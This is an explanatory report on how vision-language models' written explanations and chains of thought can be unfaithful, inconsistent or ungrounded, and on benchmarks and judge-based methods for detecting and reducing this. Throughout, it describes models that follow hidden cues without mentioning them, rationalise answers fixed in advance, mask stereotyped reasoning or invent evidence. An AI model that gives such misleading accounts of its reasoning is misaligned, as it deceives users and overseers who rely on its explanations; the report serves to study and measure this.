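# Training multimodal models to give faithful and consistent explanations

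## What a model's explanation is and the ways it can be wrong

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. A common use is visual question answering, in which a person supplies a picture and a question about it, and the model writes an answer. Most of these models can also write an explanation, which is text that gives the model's reasons for an answer. Many papers call this a rationale. An explanation that goes through several steps before the final answer is called a chain of thought.

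A model produces its explanation as it produces any other text, one word or word fragment after another. This process doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the model's answer, or even that they are true of the picture. Research on explanations mostly aims to detect these failures and train models to make fewer of them.

### Five faults in one example

Suppose a photograph shows a woman standing empty-handed in a hospital corridor, wearing a white coat with a badge that reads "cardiologist". A user asks what her job is and offers four options: (A) nurse, (B) doctor, (C) pharmacist, (D) patient. The model answers B and explains, "Her badge reads 'cardiologist', and a cardiologist is a doctor." This is a good explanation if the model chose B because of the badge. Small changes can make it a bad one in five ways.

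The explanation can contradict the answer, as when the model writes the same sentence about the badge and then gives A. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found an example of this when they asked real models which of two objects was closer to the camera. One response described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

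The explanation can misdescribe the image, as in "She is holding an X-ray up to the light." Answer B is still right, so the error does not affect a score that counts only correct answers.

An explanation can cite evidence that did not affect the model's answer. Suppose the model would answer B for anybody in a white coat, whatever the badge read. The sentence about the badge is true and supports the answer, but the badge is not why the model gave it. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, give the example of a model that cited the strings when it identified a racket. When they replaced the strings in the picture with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

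An explanation can also leave out something that affected the answer. A cue is something in the image or text that suggests an answer without being evidence for it. For example, the user adds "I think she's a nurse", the model switches to A, and its explanation mentions only that nurses work in hospital corridors. This is a silent failure, because the model follows a misleading cue and its explanation doesn't mention it. An explanation acknowledges a cue if it explicitly mentions it, whether the model followed the cue or rejected it. Cues can also be visual, such as a thicker box around one of two objects. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models acknowledge visual cues less often than written ones.

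Finally, the explanation can appeal to a stereotype: "She is a woman working in a hospital, so she is a nurse." This is a biased justification, which is an explanation that relies on a stereotype or an irrelevant feature, or hides the influence of one. Hidden influence matters for training. If a model learns to omit the stereotype but still answers A because of it, its explanation looks better and the bias is harder to find.

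### Four properties that come apart

Consistency means that the conclusion an explanation supports matches the model's answer. Visual grounding is how accurately the explanation describes what the image shows. Faithfulness is how far it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader.

An explanation can have any one of these without the other three. In the example with the photograph and the user's remark about the nurse, the model might answer A purely because of the remark.

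| Property present | Explanation for answer A | Why the other three are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "She is checking an X-ray and writing up her diagnosis, which settles the matter." | There is no X-ray, diagnosis points to B, and the remark goes unmentioned. |
| Faithfulness | "She is holding an X-ray, which points to a doctor, but you think she is a nurse, so I choose A." | There is no X-ray, the evidence points to B, and deference to the user is a poor reason. |
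| Consistency | "She is carrying an umbrella, so she is a nurse." | There is no umbrella, it would convince nobody, and the remark goes unmentioned. |
| Visual grounding | "Her badge reads 'cardiologist'." | The badge points to B, is no argument for A, and did not affect the answer. |

The plausible explanation would take in a reader who cannot see the photograph and does not look back at what A stood for.

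Plausibility and faithfulness are the easiest pair to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two in text-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and researchers on vision-language models now use the distinction too. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a component trained on human-written explanations learns to be convincing, which doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that misreports how the system reached that prediction.

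Jacovi and Goldberg's argument leads to two rules about measurement. First, people should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility. Second, if users make better decisions with explanations than without, that does not show the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some mismatch is inevitable. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social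 Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Six years later, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes measuring it as an open problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly, the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results vary with the task and the model. Consistency and visual grounding are easier to measure, at least in principle, because a checker needs only the image, the explanation and the answer. A claim that a training method made explanations "more faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test the paper used.

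### Who relies on explanations

Blind and low-vision people who use vision-language models to learn what is in front of them cannot check an explanation against the image, and neither can someone directing a distant robot. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an explanation can mislead them. Asked what time of day a photograph reflected, a model answered "noon" and cited a clock on a building and shadows from a sun at its peak. The right answer was afternoon, and the explanation never gave the time on the clock. In the paper's user study, participants judged a model's answers without seeing the images. On one set of questions, a score that combined visual grounding with how well the explanation ruled out the other options raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone. It also cut the rate at which they believed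 wrong answers by 15.4 points.

Explanations can mislead people even when they can see the image. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations led participants to rely on the advice too much, and adding a heat map of the image reduced the effect. When the advice was wrong, explanations with mostly correct clinical facts did more harm because they persuaded people to agree with it. Clinicians therefore need explanations that not only describe the image accurately but also look weak when the answer is weak.

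Developers and auditors, by contrast, read explanations to find out whether a model took a shortcut or followed a hint. An unfaithful explanation is useless to them, even if it describes the picture accurately.

### Which comes first, the answer or the reasons

In answer-first generation, a model writes its answer and then explains it. In explanation-first generation, it writes the reasons and then the answer. Because each new word depends on the words before it, an answer-first explanation cannot have influenced the answer; at best, it is an accurate report after the fact. In explanation-first generation, the reasons can influence the answer, but the model may have already determined the answer while processing the question and then written reasons that lead to it.

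The most direct evidence for this comes from text-only models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activations of five small models from 2024 just before the chain of thought began. A simple linear classifier could usually predict the final yes-or-no answer from these activations, scoring above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations towards the opposite answer often flipped the outcome, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. The chains of thought then adapted to the imposed answer. Some included false claims, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, while others had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them.

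The exception was logical deduction, where the scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on this task, so the models probably did use the text to work out part of the answer. Written reasoning can affect an answer even when the model does not need it. Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but on questions about anachronisms, replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half of every model's answers.

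Vision-language models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut short the reasoning chains of 18 models at successive points and measured the probability of each answer. Models often favoured their final answer before the chain began or within its first few steps, and the later steps mostly reinforced it. On mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained specifically for multi-step reasoning kept gaining accuracy as more of the chain became available, while ordinary instruction-following models barely changed.

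A simpler check is to ask for the answer first and then for the reasons first, and compare the answers. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) did this with two models of about seven billion parameters in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. On easier everyday questions, Qwen2.5-VL gave the same answer in both orders 91.5% of the time. When it had to recognise that a sentence contradicted a picture, agreement fell to 58.1%, and it did much better when it wrote its reasons first. Liang and colleagues read large differences as a sign that the explanations are not tied to the decision. That reading is doubtful, since a difference may equally mean that reasons written first affected the answer. High agreement is ambiguous too. The older model, LLaVA-1.5, reached 98.7% agreement when matching captions to pictures because it nearly always chose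 the first picture, and it was right 0.8% of the time.

Asking for the answer before the explanation does not correct poor perception either. *CausalSpatial* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, found no consistent gain from this order, and the models could still write fluent explanations based on visual evidence they had misread.

### From single-task models to chains of thought

The first systems that explained answers about images were built only for that task. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected human explanations and trained a model to predict an answer. A second component then used the answer, question and image to write a justification and mark the relevant part of the image. When asked "Is this a healthy meal?", the model answered no, mentioned the hot dog and pointed to it. People correctly judged whether the model's answer was right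 70% of the time with these explanations, and 57.5% of the time without them. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that such justifications do not follow the system's processing. They kept only the human explanations that depended on the same parts of the image as the model's answer. For a picture of surfing, they accepted an explanation centred on the surfer and rejected one centred on the waves, because the model's answer had depended on the surfer. About 30% of the human explanations failed this test, though the explaining component may have caused some of these failures. This is a problem for treating human explanations as the ideal, because a person can give a good reason that the model did not use.

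Systems were hard to compare until *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark by Maxime Kayser and colleagues, evaluated four models in the same way on three datasets. Human raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer, given the image and the question. They chose yes, weak yes, weak no or no, scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The explanation score S_E is the average of these ratings over the questions the model answered correctly. The overall score is S_O = S_T × S_E, where S_T is the model's score on the task itself. The best model reached an S_E of 68.5 out of 100, against 79.3 for human-written explanations. Depending on the model, raters marked 16% to 25% of explanations as untrue to the image. A typical error would be "a person riding a surfboard" for a picture of a surfing dog.

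By Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, this measures plausibility and, to some extent, visual grounding. One model that worked from little more than a list of object labels came second, which suggests that a system could do well on convincing language alone. Wrong answers count as zero whatever the explanation, even though they are where a reader most needs to know what happened. Kayser and colleagues left faithfulness to future work.

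Models soon stopped using a separate component to explain their answers. *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) used a single model to write both the answer and the explanation, and today's general-purpose models write explanations on request or produce long chains of thought before answering. This removed the objection that one system was explaining another's decision, but the work on early commitment shows that it did not make the explanations faithful.

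There are three main ways to train a model to explain itself better. Fine-tuning on examples teaches it to reproduce explanations written by people or other models. Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two responses to the same input with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to make the better response more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning samples complete responses, or rollouts, from the model and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this by comparing each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same question.

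Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer and proper format regardless of the content of the reasoning, so reasoning that invents an X-ray gets the same reward as reasoning that reads the badge. To reward the reasoning as well, developers often use a judge model, a second model that scores explanations. Researchers also use judge models in evaluation. *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) describes models that crop or zoom into an image while they reason and so look grounded in it, although the crops neither improve their perception nor help them reach the right answer.

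## Checking an explanation against the answer and the image

A checker can test consistency and visual grounding by reading a finished response, without altering the input or looking inside the model. This makes both tests practical to run on thousands of responses. The checker is usually a judge model, so the results depend on what the judge reads and how its instructions define an error.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

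Suppose a model's reasoning derives X = −11, and the model then gives 10 as its final answer. If 10 is correct, an accuracy score treats the response as a success. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give this example and describe a judge that catches such cases in four steps:

1. Extract the conclusion that the reasoning implies.
2. Extract the final answer and put it in a standard form. If the answer is an option letter and the prompt lists the options, replace the letter with the text of the option.
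3. Compare the two, ignoring trivial differences such as a missing unit or a different number format.
4. Abstain if the response has no valid answer. Abstentions do not count as inconsistent.

For the photograph of the cardiologist discussed earlier, the reasoning "Her badge reads 'cardiologist', and a cardiologist is a doctor" implies "doctor". If the final answer is A, the second step converts the letter to "nurse", and the judge marks the response as inconsistent.

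Jia and colleagues compute three rates from these judgements. The inconsistency rate is the share of all responses in which the reasoning and the answer conflict. The correct-but-inconsistent rate is the share of all responses in which the answer is right but the reasoning supports a different answer. Reliability-conditioned accuracy is ordinary accuracy minus the correct-but-inconsistent rate.

Here is an example with 200 responses and no abstentions:

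| | Reasoning supports the answer | Reasoning contradicts the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Answer wrong | 58 | 22 | 80 |

Accuracy is 120/200, or 60%. The correct-but-inconsistent rate is 18/200, or 9%, so reliability-conditioned accuracy is 51%. The inconsistency rate also includes the 22 contradictions among the wrong answers, which makes it 40/200, or 20%.

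All these rates divide by the total number of responses, which makes a model that is often wrong look more consistent than it is. In the example, the rate is only 9%, but 15% of the correct answers contradict their reasoning. Jia and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any further training show the same effect. Its correct-but-inconsistent rate was 1.4% on both MathVision and WeMath, two mathematics benchmarks. But it answered 26.2% of MathVision questions correctly and 58.0% of WeMath questions, so contradictions were more than twice as common among its correct MathVision answers. A comparison of two models should therefore include the rate among correct answers as well as the rate among all responses.

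The full test used 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five benchmarks. The untrained model was inconsistent on 5.9% of multiple-choice questions and 1.8% of open-ended ones. Outcome-only reinforcement learning greatly increased both rates. In inconsistent multiple-choice responses, the model typically reached one option in its reasoning and then gave the letter of another, or guessed the nearest option. In inconsistent open-ended responses, it more often derived one result and then reported a different number without deriving it.

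The judge also makes mistakes. Some questions show the options only in the image, so a text-only judge may wrongly report a contradiction when the reasoning describes a particular shape and the answer is the letter C. The judge can also treat a provisional answer early in the reasoning as the conclusion and miss a brief correction later. Both errors inflate the inconsistency rate. Jia and colleagues found them by inspecting judgements by hand, but don't report how often they occur. Flagged responses to questions with pictorial options are a good place to start checking this judge's results.

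"Reliability-conditioned" overstates what the last measure checks. The judge compares the reasoning only with the answer, so a response still counts as reliable if the model invents an X-ray, concludes that the woman is a doctor and answers "doctor". The measure also works only for questions with one checkable answer, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing the reasoning with the image

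Chains of thought mix descriptions of the image with inferences from those descriptions. A checker can compare a description such as "The badge reads 'cardiologist'" with the photograph, but not an inference such as "A cardiologist is a doctor". Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) built a test on this distinction in *Journey Before Destination*. It measures what they call "visual faithfulness" and this report calls visual grounding.

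Their judge model first describes the image, to focus it on what is there. It then labels each sentence in the chain as perception or reasoning, and each perception sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The unfaithful perception rate is the fraction of perception sentences across the whole dataset that are inaccurate. One of their examples is a four-sentence chain about which of two solutions contains more solute. Two sentences count particles in the picture, and an annotator marked one of them as wrong, so the rate for that chain is 50%.

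To validate the judge, the researchers annotated 300 chains and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 on the number of perception sentences and 0.69 on the number of inaccurate ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, scored similarly, with 0.94 and 0.66. Asking Claude to justify each label lowered its score on inaccurate sentences to 0.65.

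A score of 0.69 is acceptable by the usual standards, but it measures agreement on the number of inaccurate sentences in each chain. If the annotator and the judge each found one, they agreed, even if they flagged different sentences. The chains averaged only 0.6 inaccurate sentences. The evidence therefore supports using the judge to compare average rates more than relying on it to assess a particular sentence.

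Uppaal and colleagues also used a judge to repair chains without training the model. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first perception sentence with an error that matters to the question. The vision-language model is then told that this sentence misdescribes the image and has up to three attempts to rewrite it. It continues reasoning from the new sentence, and the detector checks the continuation in the same way until the chain is finished.

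They tested four models with seven billion parameters each, all made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B for multi-step reasoning. The three benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on perception. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Unfaithful perception rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
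| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

The figures before repair show that accuracy is a poor substitute for a grounding test. On MMVP, OpenVLThinker described the images least accurately but answered the most questions correctly, while MM-Eureka described them most accurately but answered the fewest correctly. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show that a more accurate model is not always better grounded.

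Repair reduced the error rate in every case, and accuracy usually rose too. The exception was OpenVLThinker, which lost three points. Of the 5,532 sentences that the detector flagged, the models failed to fix 2,217 (40%) in three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues think the model probably can't make out the relevant detail in these cases, so further attempts would not help.

Most of the improvement depends on using a stronger model as the detector. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own sentences on MMVP, its error rate fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, and its accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 33.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. Better descriptions therefore don't reliably produce better answers. The main results are also somewhat circular, because one Claude model chose which sentences to repair and another scored the outcome. If both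 misread an image in the same way, the error would be neither repaired nor counted.

### Spot-the-difference tests

Models can often answer ordinary questions about images by guessing from general knowledge, such as that a kitchen probably contains a stove. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this shortcut by asking models to compare two nearly identical photographs. They used an image-editing program to recolour, remove or move objects in everyday scenes, and people checked the results. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 contain one difference and are graded as easy, medium or hard, mainly by how crowded the scene is and how small the change is. The other 1,000 contain two to five differences.

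For the pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues asked each model whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. The contradiction rate is how often a model said yes to both. The contradiction is between two responses, so a judge that reads one response at a time would miss it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 5.0% on easy pairs to 22.8% on hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. When these models could not make out the difference, they tended to say yes to whichever question they were asked.

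Some other models contradicted themselves less as the task became harder. The contradiction rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones, because it gave the same wrong answer more often. Every pair contains a difference, but the model labeled 90.1% of hard pairs as identical, up from 76.0% of easy ones. A consistency score can therefore improve when a model detects fewer differences, so it should always appear next to accuracy.

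The pairs with several differences test the content of the explanation. The model first counts the differences. A second prompt then states that count as fact and asks the model to find them. GPT-4o, as judge, checks each difference the model describes against the true list, and the score is the proportion that match. This design can lead a model to invent differences to reach the number it reported. GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models, scored 58.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.3%. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the best current models.

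GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on noticing that the pictures differed. Lv and colleagues describe the gap between 92.5% and 58.3% as "seeing but lying", which is a stronger claim than the scores support. Noticing that something has changed is much easier than saying what changed. And since there are no identical pairs, a model that always answered "different" would score 100% on noticing.

Lv and colleagues' better evidence comes from individual cases, in which they compared what models wrote with maps of which parts of the images received the most attention inside the network. In some failures, which they call perceptual blindness, the changed region received hardly any attention. In others it received a lot, but the text was still wrong. For one pair, the attention map highlighted two different foods and the model wrote that they were identical. They call this perception-reasoning dissociation and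 read it as proof that the model extracted the right visual information but didn't use it. But attention to a region doesn't show that the model extracted the right detail from it, and they acknowledge that attention weights can be diffuse and don't necessarily cause the output.

The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because a model that misses a detail needs better perception, while one that detects it but writes something else needs a closer link between perception and text. Lv and colleagues tried to address both without training. Their method, SAGE, strengthens attention to the image, dampens the layers that tend to override it, and favours words that become less likely when the key regions are masked. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of described differences that were real rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, so about two thirds were still wrong. The paper uses "CR" for both the contradiction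 rate, where lower is better, and a consistency ratio, where higher is better.

### When the answer is a matter of judgement

It is easier to check whether a badge says "cardiologist" than whether a poster would persuade someone to drink less coffee. People who agree about the poster can also have different good reasons for their answer. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image persuasively conveys a given message, and why.

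The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct answer. Four people had rated each image from 0 to 10, and they disagreed widely. Some were also much harsher than others, so Lee and colleagues converted each rating into a vote relative to that person's other ratings. A score in the person's top quarter counted as "persuasive", a score in the bottom quarter as "unpersuasive", and anything between as no vote. They kept an image only if at least 75% of its votes agreed. The final dataset had about 1,030 image-message pairs from a collection of more than 14,000 images. This filter gives the models a reasonably stable target but leaves out the images people disagree about most, where a good explanation would be especially useful.

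Consistency was still easy to check. The judge, GPT-5, read only the explanation and inferred whether it supported the conclusion that the image was persuasive. The researchers then compared this inference with the model's answer. The judge agreed almost perfectly with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.992, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A much smaller model built to test whether one text follows from another reached 0.953, so checking consistency doesn't require an expensive judge when the conclusion is a plain yes or no.

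Yes-or-no questions make it more likely that an answer contradicting the model's reasoning will be marked correct. If the reasoning leads to the wrong option, the opposite answer must be right. In one example, a model argued that an image effectively warned people not to put flammable items near a gas stove, then answered that the image was unpersuasive, which was the correct label. In that setting, a model rewarded only for its answers gave 21 inconsistent responses, and 17 of them were correct.

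Visual grounding was much harder to judge. An explanation might interpret the image, for example by saying that a slumped figure conveys loneliness or that a skull stands for danger. A checker that accepts only literal facts will reject such interpretations. Lee and colleagues tried a checker of this kind, which split each explanation into separate facts and verified every one, and it rejected many explanations that people had accepted. Their final rule allows interpretations of mood, symbolism and composition if something visible supports them. It still rejects calling people "security personnel" if the image shows only ordinary clothes and identification badges, and it requires a quotation from a sign to match the sign, including any garbled words in an AI-generated picture.

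When GPT-5 judged each explanation as a whole, its agreement with the majority of three people was low, with a kappa of 0.145. Clearer rules, five worked examples and a newer judge, GPT-6-astra, raised kappa to 0.418. On a fresh set of 300 explanations, the new judge disagreed with the majority on 42, and in 33 of those it rejected an explanation that the majority accepted. The judge is therefore more useful for picking out explanations that are probably sound than for estimating how many are unsound.

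An explanation can also pass both tests and still be a bad argument. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called an image persuasive because it showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. This explanation matches the image and supports the answer, but the human raters found the image unpersuasive. Lee and colleagues found that models often treated the mere presence of a relevant object as proof that an image was persuasive. Neither test measures whether the evidence is strong enough, which is often what a reader most wants to know on questions of judgement.

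### Passing both tests without being faithful

Both tests compare the image, the explanation and the answer, but none of these shows how the model arrived at the answer. One model might rely on the cardiologist's badge to choose B, while another would choose B for anyone in a white coat. Both can write the same response, and a judge then has to give them the same score.

Uppaal and colleagues note that a model can also reach its answer without using its written chain, as in the experiments on early commitment. The chain's perception sentences can still be accurate. The judge also misses omissions, because it looks for errors in what the model wrote. If the user suggests B and the model picks B for that reason but cites only the badge, the judge finds no error.

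Inconsistency is some evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, and poor grounding is weaker evidence. When the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another, the reasoning cannot be a full account of how the model reached its answer. But a model that mistakes a folder for an X-ray may report exactly what led it to answer "doctor". If a developer removes the mention of the X-ray, the explanation becomes more accurate about the photograph and possibly less accurate about the model.

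Lee and colleagues found that training can improve some of these properties while weakening another. They trained four small models on explanations written by larger ones. On average, the proportion of grounded explanations rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, and consistency rose from 90.3% to 99.1%. They also edited each image to weaken the evidence that the explanation cited and recorded how often the model became less confident in its original answer. That figure fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. LLaVA-1.6 had the largest drop, at 22 points, while Gemma 3's figure rose by six. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' explanations listed many visual details, including some that mattered little to the decision, and that the smaller models learned to cite such details too.

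## Testing by editing the evidence an explanation cites

When two models both answer "doctor" and cite the woman's "cardiologist" badge, an experiment can show which of them used it. The experimenter edits the badge to read "pharmacist", leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, and asks the question again. The model that used the badge should now answer "pharmacist". A model that relied on the white coat will still answer "doctor", and may still cite the "cardiologist" badge even though it is no longer in the picture.

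An explanation that cites the badge implies that the badge mattered. An intervention test checks this by changing the badge.

### From an explanation to an edited image

Ding and colleagues, who tested the racket without strings, call their procedure explanation-driven counterfactual testing. It has six steps:

1. Get the response. The model answers a question about an image. In the same conversation, it then gives its reason and the visual features that mattered most.
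2. Extract the cited concepts. A language model lists the features that the explanation presents as support. Each is an object, such as a car, or an attribute, such as the oval shape of a ball. The test uses at most two, starting with the most important.
3. Edit the image. The language model writes an instruction for each concept, and an image-editing model carries it out. The second edit is applied on top of the first.
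4. Verify that the edit is local. Software outlines the target object, aligns the two pictures and counts the pixels that changed inside and outside the outline.
5. Ask the same question about the edited image, and get a new answer and explanation.
6. Score the new response with a judge model.

An edit passes the fourth step if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. Edits that fail get one retry. About a fifth of them then pass, and the researchers exclude the rest. The 30% limit is loose, since a quarter of the background could change without failing the edit, but the check seems to work in practice. Two people reviewed 128 edits, and the software agreed with one of them on 89.8% of cases and with the other on 95.3%. The reviewers agreed with each other on 86.7%.

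The judge gives two scores for each edit, and each is 0 or 1. Answer consistency (AC) is 1 if the new answer fits the edited scene. Explanation faithfulness (EF) is 1 if the new explanation relies only on evidence that is still valid after the edit. The counterfactual consistency score is the product of the two, averaged over the *k* edits:

CCS = (1/*k*) × Σ (AC × EF)

Suppose a model answers B and explains, "She is wearing a white coat, and her badge reads 'cardiologist'." The test edits the coat and then the badge:

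| | Edit 1: the white coat becomes a grey cardigan | Edit 2: the badge now reads "pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | B, doctor | C, pharmacist |
| New explanation | "Her white coat shows that she is a doctor." | "Her badge reads 'pharmacist'." |
| Answer consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation faithfulness | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 1 |

The overall score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. After the first edit, the answer is still right because the badge still reads "cardiologist", but the explanation cites a coat that the edit removed.

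The explanation score measures whether the new explanation is true of the edited picture, so it is closer to a test of visual grounding than of faithfulness. The judge works from the edit instructions and the model's two responses, without seeing the picture. If the editor carries out an instruction badly and the verification step misses the error, the judge will score the model against the intended edit rather than the picture the model was shown.

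### When the same answer is still right

A stricter test would require every edit to change the response. An earlier version of the work, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), used roughly this rule. If an explanation cited a feature as decisive, altering that feature had to change the output in a predictable way.

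The stricter rule would penalise a model for honestly giving several good reasons for one answer. In an example from the 2026 version, a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. With the headlights removed, the object is still plainly a car, so the answer should stay the same. The new explanation can mention that the headlights are missing, or rely on the tyres and windscreen, but it must no longer cite the headlights as evidence.

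The more lenient rule also has a drawback. If the answer stays the same, the model may have weighed several clues, or it may never have used the one it cited. The second edit helps by removing another clue from the same picture, but the test makes no further edits. The judge also has to decide whether the remaining evidence is enough to support the answer. In one real item, the editor replaced an oval rugby ball with a round football. The model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval. The rest of the picture may have supported "rugby", but the score was 0 because the explanation was wrong about the ball.

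### Scores on 300 items

The benchmark has 300 pairs of images and questions. Of these, 160 are everyday scenes that require general knowledge, 80 are driving scenes, and 60 test spatial relations in three dimensions. This table gives the results for six models, with 95% confidence intervals for the overall score:

| Model | AC after first edit | EF after first edit | Overall score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
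| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 (0.38–0.49) |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 (0.42–0.53) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 (0.51–0.62) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 (0.55–0.65) |

Even the best model failed about 40% of the time. After the first edit, every model scored higher on its answers than on its explanations, so the models sometimes gave a suitable answer while citing evidence that was no longer there. Spatial questions were the hardest for all six models, with Gemini scoring 0.43 and Gemma 0.22.

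The ranking is less certain than the general finding. Many intervals overlap, and five runs with Gemini gave a mean of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04, even with the same judge and image editor. Each model is also tested on edits based on its own explanations, so some models may get easier tests. The researchers chose items that were sensitive to edits, so the scores do not estimate how often explanations fail on ordinary questions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

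Two annotators gave the same overall judgement on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those 88. This is evidence that the automatic judge scored the responses correctly, but not that a high score means an explanation is faithful, because the annotators had no way of knowing whether it was.

### Edited images as training data

Ding and colleagues also used the edited images as training examples, with 48 driving scenes and questions about how many axles a vehicle had. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 69.0% of questions correctly on the original images and 34.5% on the edited ones. Its initial training loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, was about four times higher on the edited images (0.71 against 0.18). In the held-out examples the paper shows, the model's attention maps became more concentrated around the axles during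 fine-tuning.

This is evidence that the edited images are hard, and hard examples can be useful for training, but a high loss can also come from poor edits or wrong labels. The researchers did not measure the counterfactual consistency score after training, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved. The training answers were single numbers, with no explanations to learn from. The accuracy figures are also unclear, since neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 48.

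### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Another approach leaves the image's content unchanged and estimates which parts of the input affected the answer and which affected the explanation. If the coat drove the answer but the badge drove the explanation, the two are inconsistent. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced a measure that does this, CC-SHAP, for text models. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) applied it to vision-language models.

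CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are pieces of the input, such as words and image patches, and the winnings are the probability of the model's next word. CC-SHAP hides different combinations of pieces to measure how much each piece raises or lowers that probability on average. It divides each piece's value by the sum of the absolute values, so that values for different output words are comparable, then averages over all the words in the answer. Repeating this for the explanation gives a second list of contributions. The CC-SHAP score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

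Suppose an input has only three pieces: the coat, the badge and the question. They contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the explanation. The cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions is 0.17/0.66, or about 0.26. The score is low because the coat contributes most to the answer, while the badge contributes most to the explanation.

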